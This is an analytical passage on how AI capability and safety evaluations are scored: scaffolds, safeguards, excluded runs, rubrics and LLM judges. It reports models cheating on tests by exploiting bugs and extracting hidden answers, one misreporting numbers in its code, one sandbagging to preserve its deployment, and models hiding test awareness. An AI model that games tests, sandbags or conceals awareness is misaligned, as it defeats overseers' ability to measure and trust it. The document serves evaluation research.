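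The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These figures leave out attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools. For GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold changed the score on the same questions by only 6 points.

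On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model depended on the scaffold as much as the least capable one, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend on it less. No scaffold was best throughout. Opus did best with ReAct on the easier questions, but the plan-first scaffold did best on the harder ones, with about a third as many tool calls as ReAct. Evaluators therefore cannot rely on one strong scaffold for every model, or assume that the setup that uses the most computing gets the best performance.

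Weak scaffolds may matter more for safety verdicts than for model rankings, because a danger threshold is an absolute level. Starace cites work by Ndzomga, who tested 33 scaffolds and found that the ranking of models stayed stable even though their absolute scores became harder to predict.

### Old models and unreported settings

Academic papers also shape opinion about what AI can do, and many test weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

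This figure also depends on how Gringras and Salahshoor estimated test dates, which most papers do not report. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those may be the more careful papers, but the true size of the lag is uncertain.

Unreported settings are at least as serious a problem. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text the auditors could read, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Small handicaps can also add up to a large one. If each of nine settings preserves 90% of a model's ability, and the effects are independent, together they preserve 39%. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the model tested. The audit does not show that any particular paper would have reached a different conclusion with a better model, but a policymaker who reads that AI cannot do something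 often has no way to check how hard the researchers tried.

### With or without safeguards

Evaluators must also decide whether to test a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 30% of them. It will score 42%, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals will underestimate its ability. With strong safeguards the effect is much larger. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%, so a low score from the public version of Astra would mostly measure refusals.

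Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting round them or stealing the model, while testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user can get from the product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should do both, and found that most reported only one. OpenAI published both kinds of result for its o1 model. Anthropic reported on versions of Claude that seldom refuse, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place.

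A small experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows why one kind of test is not enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers reworded the questions as requests from someone trying to make a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models look equally risky on the knowledge test alone, but without that test evaluators would not see how much o1 could reveal if its safeguards failed.

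Elicitation choices can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards when it tested Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

### Limits on outside testers

Outside evaluators often cannot choose when to stop. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Many also share a single connection with other testers, and its usage is capped, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time available. They may have to stop while the score is still rising. If the system card then reports that outside experts found no dangerous capability, readers need to know how many days and tokens the experts had.

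Testing conditions vary. Irregular thanked OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it could conduct on Astra. But Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" to keep their access, so public thanks are weak evidence of the conditions evaluators get in general.

### Matching the effort to an attacker

Developers can reply that the aim is to prevent harm, so evaluators should try as hard as a realistic attacker could but don't need to find a model's absolute limit. On this view, a capability that appears only after a year's work by a large research team is weak evidence of the risk from a criminal gang.

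Several developers have accepted this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks partly on whether they justify their elicitation methods as matching the efforts of threat actors. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored 0%. These scores reflect what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less in practice.

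The principle does not justify small token budgets for cyberattacks, because large budgets are cheap. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. The quickest successful run on its hardest network cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Evaluations become expensive because evaluators need many tasks and repeated runs, whereas an attacker may care about only one target.

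An attacker can also make more attempts than an evaluator. At $10 a run, someone with $1,000 can make 100 attempts. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who makes five runs has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. So an evaluator can match the attacker's token budget for each run and still miss a success that the attacker would probably get.

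The feedback a model gets during a test should also match the threat. McFadyen and colleagues think that telling a model whether its answer is right is most realistic when something outside the model can check the answer, as when someone runs an exploit. A would-be poisoner usually has no such check, so a test with feedback could overstate the danger.

Evaluators must still decide which attacker to assume. A lone amateur, a criminal group and a state intelligence service have very different budgets and skills, and each may be a reasonable choice for some threat. An evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can explain away almost any success by the model. If the model breaks into a network only with 100 million tokens and an expert-built scaffold, the evaluator can say that the relevant attacker has neither. The choice also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, and ten of the 12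 companies scored 10% or less for plans to track such changes.

Evaluators can commit to an attacker and a budget beforehand, or publish the score at every budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Readers can then look up the score for the attacker they are worried about. Publishing the scaffold is harder because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out, methods that draw out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

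Evaluators cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet. METR has outlined research to help set a "safety margin", an allowance for later improvements that evaluators would add to a model's measured ability. It is hard to tell from the results so far how large the margin should be. A margin of 5 points would have more than covered the gain from extra tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, but less than half of the average gain on FrontierMath and about a sixth of the largest scaffold effect on GAIA.

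## Which runs count

Once the runs are finished, evaluators decide which to trust. They can exclude a run from the calculation or reclassify it, which means keeping it but changing its score. Suppose a model passes 55 of 100 runs and ten of the passes look suspect. If the evaluators accept them, the score is 55%. Excluding them gives 45 out of 90, or 50%, and reclassifying them as failures gives 45%. If ten of the failures are suspect instead, excluding them raises the score to 55 out of 90, or 61%.

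### Crashes and broken tasks

Evaluators usually have good reason to exclude a run that crashed through no fault of the model, as AISI did with the GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. But the chance of a crash can depend on how well the model is doing, because a successful run ends early, while a failing one continues to the time limit and has longer to crash. Suppose half of a model's runs at a task would succeed after 10 hours, the other half would fail at a 40-hour limit, and the software has a 1% chance of crashing in any hour. About 10% of the runs that would have succeeded crash, as do about 33% of those that would have failed. The true pass rate is 50%, but excluding the crashed runs gives 57%, and counting them as failures gives 45%. Replacing each crashed run with a fresh one also gives 57%, so the evaluators would need to resume crashed runs from a saved point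 to avoid the bias.

Runs of this length are realistic. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into AISI's network.

The time limit is part of the test, so counting a timeout as a failure is correct if the claim is about what the model can do within the limit. Excluding timeouts removes mostly failures, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

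Excluding broken tasks raises the score if the tasks are impossible and lowers it if a flaw lets models pass without the skill being tested. Evaluators might keep both kinds to preserve comparisons with earlier models, but the score is then a poor guide to whether a model has reached an absolute threshold.

Graders also make errors, and what reviewers expect can affect whether they blame a cheating flag on the grader or the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 through tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model cheated so rarely that peralice took the few runs marked as cheating for grader errors after skimming them. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. If peralice had only skimmed the runs, peralice would have counted real cheating as honest work.

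### Refusals and diverted runs

Counting refusals as failures shows what a user gets from the tested version of a model, but it can understate the model's ability. Excluding refusals can also misstate it. If a model refuses 30 of 100 dangerous tasks and solves 42 of the other 70, excluding the refusals gives a pass rate of 60%, but this measures the model's ability only if the refused tasks are as hard as the rest. A model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, and those may also be the hardest. Its true pass rate could be anywhere from 42%, if it could have solved none of the refused tasks, to 72%, if it could have solved them all. An evaluator who wants to rule out a rate of 65% therefore can't do so with these runs and needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

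A safety filter can also divert a request to a different model. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 came back online in July 2026 with a new filter for security-related requests, and its score on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only three of the 12 tasks had reached Fable 5. The filter had sent the other nine to another model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero. People concluded that Fable 5 had got worse, but three perfect scores spread over 12 tasks would average 25, so the diversions alone could account for the drop.

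Scoring the diverted runs as zero is defensible if the question is how useful Fable 5 is to someone with code to debug. Scoring the other model's answers would measure the combined product, which is probably a better guide for customers. Excluding the diverted runs would come closest to measuring Fable 5's own ability, but three tasks are too few for that. The problem could be worse in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a filter is designed to catch the requests that such a test contains. Evaluators who don't check which model answered could report that the model lacks an ability when the filter had diverted the requests.

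### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tested it on a suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

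METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

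The estimate depended on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance variation but assumes one way of treating cheating, so it contains neither of the other two estimates. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

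Each treatment relies on a guess about how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would always have failed, counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded, and excluding them assumes it would have done about as well as in the runs where it didn't cheat. Neither extreme is likely, so the true figure is probably between 11 and 270 hours, which is too wide a range to be much use.

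METR has good reasons for its standard method. A model that reads the answer has not done the task, and METR scored earlier models the same way. But the method lowers scores more for models that cheat often. Transformer notes that Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Some of that gap may reflect how often Sol cheats, so the method can distort comparisons between models even though it treats them all alike.

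### What a cheating run shows

A successful cheat is evidence of skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Evaluators testing cyberattack ability could reasonably count getting into a hidden file as a success, since that may be the skill they want to measure. METR, however, was asking about software work and AI research. This skill would be little help in designing a better training method, because there is no hidden file containing the answer.

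Cheating also doesn't show that the model was unable to do the task honestly, since it may just have found a quicker way. A model that cheats after several honest attempts has probably reached its limit, but if it cheats at once, the run doesn't show whether it could have succeeded honestly.

Cheating on a task sometimes takes more skill than completing it. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. It is reasonable to score such a run as a failure, because the benchmark is meant to test search, but a reader who saw only the score would not learn that the model could do this.

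Evaluators can also close the loophole and run the task again, or change the instructions. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat. In peralice's experiment, adding a line that told the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment used one artificial set-up, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". If they hold up, such a warning would reduce cheating more in some models than in others. It would also tell the model that it is being tested, which is another reason to distrust the run.

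### Was METR's conclusion justified?

METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Based on this evidence, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

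There are good reasons for this view. METR needed only enough evidence to make a very large jump unlikely, not a precise time horizon, and a model that far ahead would probably stand out on several benchmarks. METR also published all three estimates. If it had applied its standard rule without comment, it would have reported 11.3 hours, the most reassuring of the three. Sol later failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, which fits METR's view, though hacking a network is a different skill from AI research.

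The trend, however, is weak evidence here, because it predicts an ordinary advance for every new model, including one that departs from it. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but they came from the developer, and in its summary METR does not name the benchmarks or explain how they scored cheating. If cheating counted as success, Sol's scores were too high and METR's conclusion is stronger than it looks. If it counted as failure, the scores may understate Sol's ability, as the 11.3-hour estimate may.

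A comparison with the state of the art is also reassuring only if the leading models are themselves below the threshold. A few weeks earlier, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, again relying partly on the trend and on information from the developer. So tests had not found the limits of at least one of the models that made Sol look unremarkable.

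METR's verdict on Sol is reasonable as a best guess, but the evidence was too weak for a rule-out. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight, although it said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

This kind of evidence was once a fallback but has since become the main source. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own. In such an assessment, the developer has already decided which runs count in most of the scores the outside evaluator sees.

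### A fault in the set-up

A fault can affect every run, and excluding the affected runs then leaves nothing. This happened in a test AISI published in December 2026, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on its hardest network. The models were supposed to break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them fake connections from inside, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). They could therefore reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials.

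AISI kept the runs, disclosed the fault and changed its description of what the test had measured. According to Thesis9, AISI now says the models effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the next version of the network, AISI will separately test models that start outside it and models that start inside it.

This was sound, because AISI narrowed its claim to match what had happened. Repeating the runs would have been even better. Another 12 would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, though AISI had tested a pre-release version of that model over four days in November and may no longer have had access to it.

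The fault made the attack easier, so the Astra models' successes are weaker evidence that they could break in from outside, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are stronger evidence of its limits. Zorz lists other conditions that probably helped the attackers. For example, AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for an attacker who starts with a foothold, but the floor could be lower for one who starts outside.

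### Runs in which the model seems to know it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, including by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw Meta's Muse Spark name Apollo and METR in its reasoning and sandbag to preserve its deployment. Keeping runs like these understates what a model can do. In tests of how a model behaves, recognising the test could make it look safer than it is, if it behaves better when tested, or more dangerous. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. Another account of that research, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, adds that the effect differs between models, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction.

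To exclude these runs, evaluators must first identify them. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer reports that OpenAI warns in its system card that this might mean the model notices tests less often, or that it notices them but doesn't say so. A study of about 32,000 runs by six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. The study is correlational, but it suggests that searching transcripts for phrases such as "this is a test" would miss many of the affected runs.

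METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. By that reasoning, it is not entirely good news that Fable 5.2 cheated less when peralice told it about the benchmark.

Anthropic looks for test awareness in a model's internal states as well as in its words. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored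 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that this reduces its confidence in the model's safety.

cheema credits the company with a serious effort to measure test awareness but has two complaints. Confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is. The system card also gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

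The second complaint matters more for deciding which runs to count. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 2% of the transcripts scored below 6 and in none of the others. The overall rate would be 1.1%, and excluding the 43% that scored 6 or higher would nearly double it. If the model instead misbehaved more when it thought nothing was at stake, excluding those transcripts would lower the rate. Without knowing which is the case, a reader cannot tell whether the published audit is too reassuring or too alarming.

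Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic studied the effect of suppressing internal signs of test awareness in the earlier Mythos Preview. This method lets evaluators keep every scenario and compare the model's behaviour with and without that awareness, though suppressing it might also change other things about the model.

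## Scoring open-ended expert work

Planning an experiment and writing a legal analysis are tasks with no answer key, because two experts can solve the same problem differently and both be right. The real test of an experimental plan is to carry it out, which can take months, and nobody should carry out a plan for a biological weapon. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. Someone has to judge such answers by reading them, and evaluators have to decide how:

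- Who writes the rubric? Outside specialists know the subject, while a developer's staff know the model.
- How much does each criterion count? Equal weights are simple, but they treat a missing citation like a missing reagent.
- Does one fatal error fail the whole answer, or only cost a point?
- Who grades: specialists, other people with training, or a language model?
- Do the graders know which model or person wrote the answer?
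- When graders disagree, do the evaluators average the scores, take a majority vote, or ask the graders to talk it over?
- May anyone change the rubric after reading the answers?

### Average credit and full passes

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 1,235 tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which the legal AI company Harvey released in May 2026. Each task gives the model a set of emails, templates and other files, with a short request like one a law firm partner gives an associate. A language model marks the result pass or fail on each criterion in an expert-written rubric. Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 16.91% of the tasks.

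If a task has k criteria and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ. With 21 criteria and p = 0.92, the same set of answers meets 92% of the criteria on average, but only about 17% of the answers (0.92²¹) meet every criterion.

The real tasks have more criteria than that, ranging from 23 to 194 with a median of 56. The formula gives about 1% for 56 independent criteria and 15% for 23. Mythos 5 did better than this, so its misses must cluster in some of the tasks. Those tasks are probably harder, but the grader may also contribute to the clustering. *Just Ask the Model*, a comparison of AI and expert reviews of research, notes that language-model graders show halo effects, in which a good overall impression raises the marks on every criterion.

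Evaluators can also choose a rule between these two extremes. The table shows the scores that several rules would give a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 21 criteria.

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 92% |
| Share of answers that miss at most two criteria | 77% |
| Share that meet all of five essential criteria | 66% |
| Share that miss at most one criterion | 49% |
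| Share that meet all 21 criteria | 17% |

For a dangerous task, the figure to use depends on what the criteria represent. If each one is a step that has to work, and the attacker cannot tell which step is wrong, the full-pass rate is the better guide, because a plan that is 92% right may produce nothing. But rubrics often include points an attacker could do without, and someone with training may be able to repair an error or two. In that case, a full-pass rate of 17% understates the risk. The most informative rule is probably to mark the essential steps before testing and measure how often the model gets them all right, or close enough for the assumed attacker to fix the rest.

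The two measures can also show different amounts of progress. If the model in the table improved from 92% to 97% on each criterion, its average credit would rise by 5 points, but its full-pass rate would rise from 17% to 53%. A developer that publishes only average credit could miss when a model begins to produce complete plans.

Readers may not notice when two reports score the same benchmark by different rules. GDP.pdf is a set of 100 questions about dense professional documents. Its maker, Surge AI, reported that Fable 5 fully passed 29.8% of them. Anthropic ran the same questions on Mythos 5 and reported average credit of 72.7%, or 87.6% with tools. Anthropic could not reproduce Surge's numbers, and its own full-pass rates were lower than Surge's, so easier testing conditions do not explain why its average-credit scores were higher.

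### What the rubric rewards

Anthropic's tests for help with known biological weapons include two long virology tasks, in which the model plans the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task but 0.77 on the other, where the earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers, which often skipped sub-steps that earn points under the rubric. It concluded that Mythos 5 was no less capable than Mythos Preview.

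Here Anthropic rejected the reassuring reading of the score and treated the model as able to help with known weapons. Its explanation is plausible, since a specialist doesn't need every sub-step spelled out, although a novice might. But Anthropic made this judgement after seeing the score. If the model had scored 0.83, someone could have argued just as easily that it had padded its answer with trivial steps.

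Reading the answers can also expose faults in the scoring. On BenchCAD, a test of designing mechanical parts in code, Anthropic noticed that the grading program rejected some of GPT-5.5's answers over style, although the shapes were equivalent, and changed the program to accept them. A biology rubric built around one route to a pathogen would similarly fail a model that found another route. Evaluators who keep such a rubric will publish a score they know is too low. If they revise it, they can regrade every model's answers, including those that looked fine the first time, and publish both sets of scores.

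Some evaluators avoid the problem of weighting criteria by asking graders which of two answers is better overall. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, does this because adding up scores would give very different criteria equal weight. Anthropic has also used pairwise comparison in finance. On 53 older tasks, which a language model marked against reference answers, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 70.0%, slightly below Mythos Preview's 70.9%. On 294 newer tasks, a language-model grader compared pairs of answers and preferred the new model's work to Mythos Preview's 64% of the time, excluding ties. Readers would judge the new model's improvement differently depending on which result they saw, but the scoring method may not fully explain the difference because the tasks changed too.

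Comparisons of this kind are more useful for rankings than for safety decisions, because they can show that one weapon plan is better than another but not whether either would work.

### How far experts agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark. It makes graders look more consistent than they are when one mark is much more common than the others. Suppose two graders each fail 90 of 100 plans and agree on 84. Of the 18 plans that at least one of them passed, both passed only two.

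Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the graders' marks were unrelated. In the example, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often describe values above 0.6 as "substantial". A weighted version of kappa, for scores on a scale, treats near misses as partial agreement.

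Experts can disagree a great deal when scoring open-ended work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues checked how often the two researchers in one pair shared the preference of a researcher in the other pair between two proposals. Before discussion, they shared it 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

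Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the total. To build a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other experts would agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

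These filters make sense for a benchmark, which needs clear right answers, but the 77% figure applies only to the clearer cases. A safety evaluator cannot exclude a dangerous plan just because the experts are unsure about it.

According to recordings of the discussions, 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading could resolve many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Experts could reasonably keep disagreeing about these after any amount of discussion.

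A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including time to discuss it. With more time, they might have agreed more. Experts may also agree more about whether a laboratory protocol would work than about which research is worth doing. So the 53% is not an estimate for biology evaluations, but it is a good reason for evaluators to measure agreement rather than assume it.

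When agreement among graders is low, the rule for settling disagreements can determine the result. Suppose three graders each judge 40% of a model's plans workable, and their opinions are unrelated, as they nearly were in the first round of TASTE. Then 35% of the plans pass if a majority must approve, 78% if one approval is enough, and only 6% if all three must approve.

### Language models as graders

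Developers often use language models to judge answers because experts are slow and expensive. These judges have known biases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position, and the judge's own work. Judges may also use only a narrow part of the scale, which brings the scores of good and bad answers closer together.

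When Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between two proposals, reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The best judge, Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the other models' agreement with the experts was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Evaluators can design comparisons to reduce some of these biases. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the judge saw each of 1,200 pairs in both orders, without the names of the models that wrote them, and was never one of the competing models. Anthropic was less strict in its finance comparison, where the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also a competitor. Opus 4.8 preferred the new model's work to its own 74% of the time, so any bias toward its own work would have understated the new model's lead.

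The prompt given to a model judge can also affect its accuracy. In the TASTE study, the researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the models' prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, but they tested this on only 18 pairs, so the gain is about three pairs.

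Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much each of these choices contributes to the uncertainty in a score. One experiment used 141 responses by four AI models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three language models judged whether each response was safe, with different wordings of the prompt and repeated runs. Messing then divided the variance, the square of the standard error, among its sources:

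| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt wording | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording on its own | Under 0.5% |

The 12.4% shows that a change of wording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. These shifts offset each other in the average across judges, so an evaluator who tried several prompts and looked only at that average would conclude that wording hardly matters. Most evaluations, however, use only one judge, whose scores can shift with the wording.

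Adding more responses does little about this. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(judges)/M + σ²(items × judges)/(N × M)

where N is the number of items, M is the number of judges, and each σ² is the variance from that source. With one judge, the second term stays the same however large N becomes. The usual standard error leaves it out. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% too small, so a reported standard error of 5 points should have been about 11 to 17.

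More data can make a result more misleading. Messing had three judges, with five prompts each, score 4,676 contests between chatbots. With 100 contests, a 95% confidence interval from a single judge and prompt performed reasonably well. With 2,000, it contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from that one judge and prompt. For a safety benchmark, Messing estimates that using three judges with three prompts each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

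Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, and the method does not show which judge is right. Messing did not test ambiguous tasks that need open-ended reasoning, where judges may disagree even more. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work, though the findings reflect poorly on benchmarks that rely on one judge.

### Checking a model's grades against human ones

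Researchers often have people grade a small sample of answers, report a high kappa between those people and an automated judge, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this is unsafe. In simulations with scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when the weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent. A likely reason is that a noisy judge obscures small differences between groups, while a precise judge with a slight bias towards one group produces a consistent difference that looks real.

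One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models from different companies graded them, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained people also graded every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47), but the models' averaged scores did (p = 0.0002). In a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the models and the people was 0.66, so a researcher who followed common practice would have trusted the false result.

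The remedy is to use the human grades to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For an average score, the corrected estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ jᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − jᵢ)

The first term is the judge's average score over all N answers. The second is the average gap between the human score h and the judge's score j on a random sample of n answers that people also graded.

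Suppose a judge passes 46% of 1,000 answers, and the danger threshold is a pass rate of 50%. The judge's scores alone give a confidence interval of about 43% to 49%, which seems to rule out the danger. Experts then grade a random 100 of the answers and pass 51, while the judge passes 45 of the same 100. Adding this 6-point difference to the judge's 46% gives a corrected estimate of 52%. The interval, which now includes the uncertainty in the correction, is about 45% to 59%, so the result no longer rules out the danger. This can happen even if the judge and the experts agree on 90 of the 100 answers, for a kappa of 0.80.

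Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies such corrections to nine common statistical tests. In about 3.7 million simulated tests with no real difference, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%. On the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human grades, the corrected test found a significant difference 5.0% of the time.

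A biased judge can also hide a real difference, which is the greater danger in safety testing. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, scores from a judge that favoured long answers showed no difference between two versions of a system, because the better version wrote shorter answers. After correction with 15 human-graded answers per version, the better version led by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. A more capable model may write less, as Mythos 5 did in its virology answers.

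The judge's scores are still worth having, because they make a small set of human grades go further. The effective number of human grades is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With 30 human grades, 300 answers in all and a ρ² of 0.4, that is about 47. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per group and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

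Correcting an AI judge's scores with a sample of expert grades works only if evaluators choose the sample at random and do not use it to tune the judge. If they pick answers that look odd, or adjust the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with the experts, their estimate of the judge's error will be wrong. The correction also assumes the expert grades are correct. If experts agree with one another only 53% of the time, the corrected score depends on which experts the evaluators hired.

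### Holistic expert judgement

Evaluators can ask experts for an overall verdict instead of adding up scores on separate criteria. Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgement to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed its higher biological and chemical threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. Specialists probed the model, and teams used it to plan hypothetical attacks.

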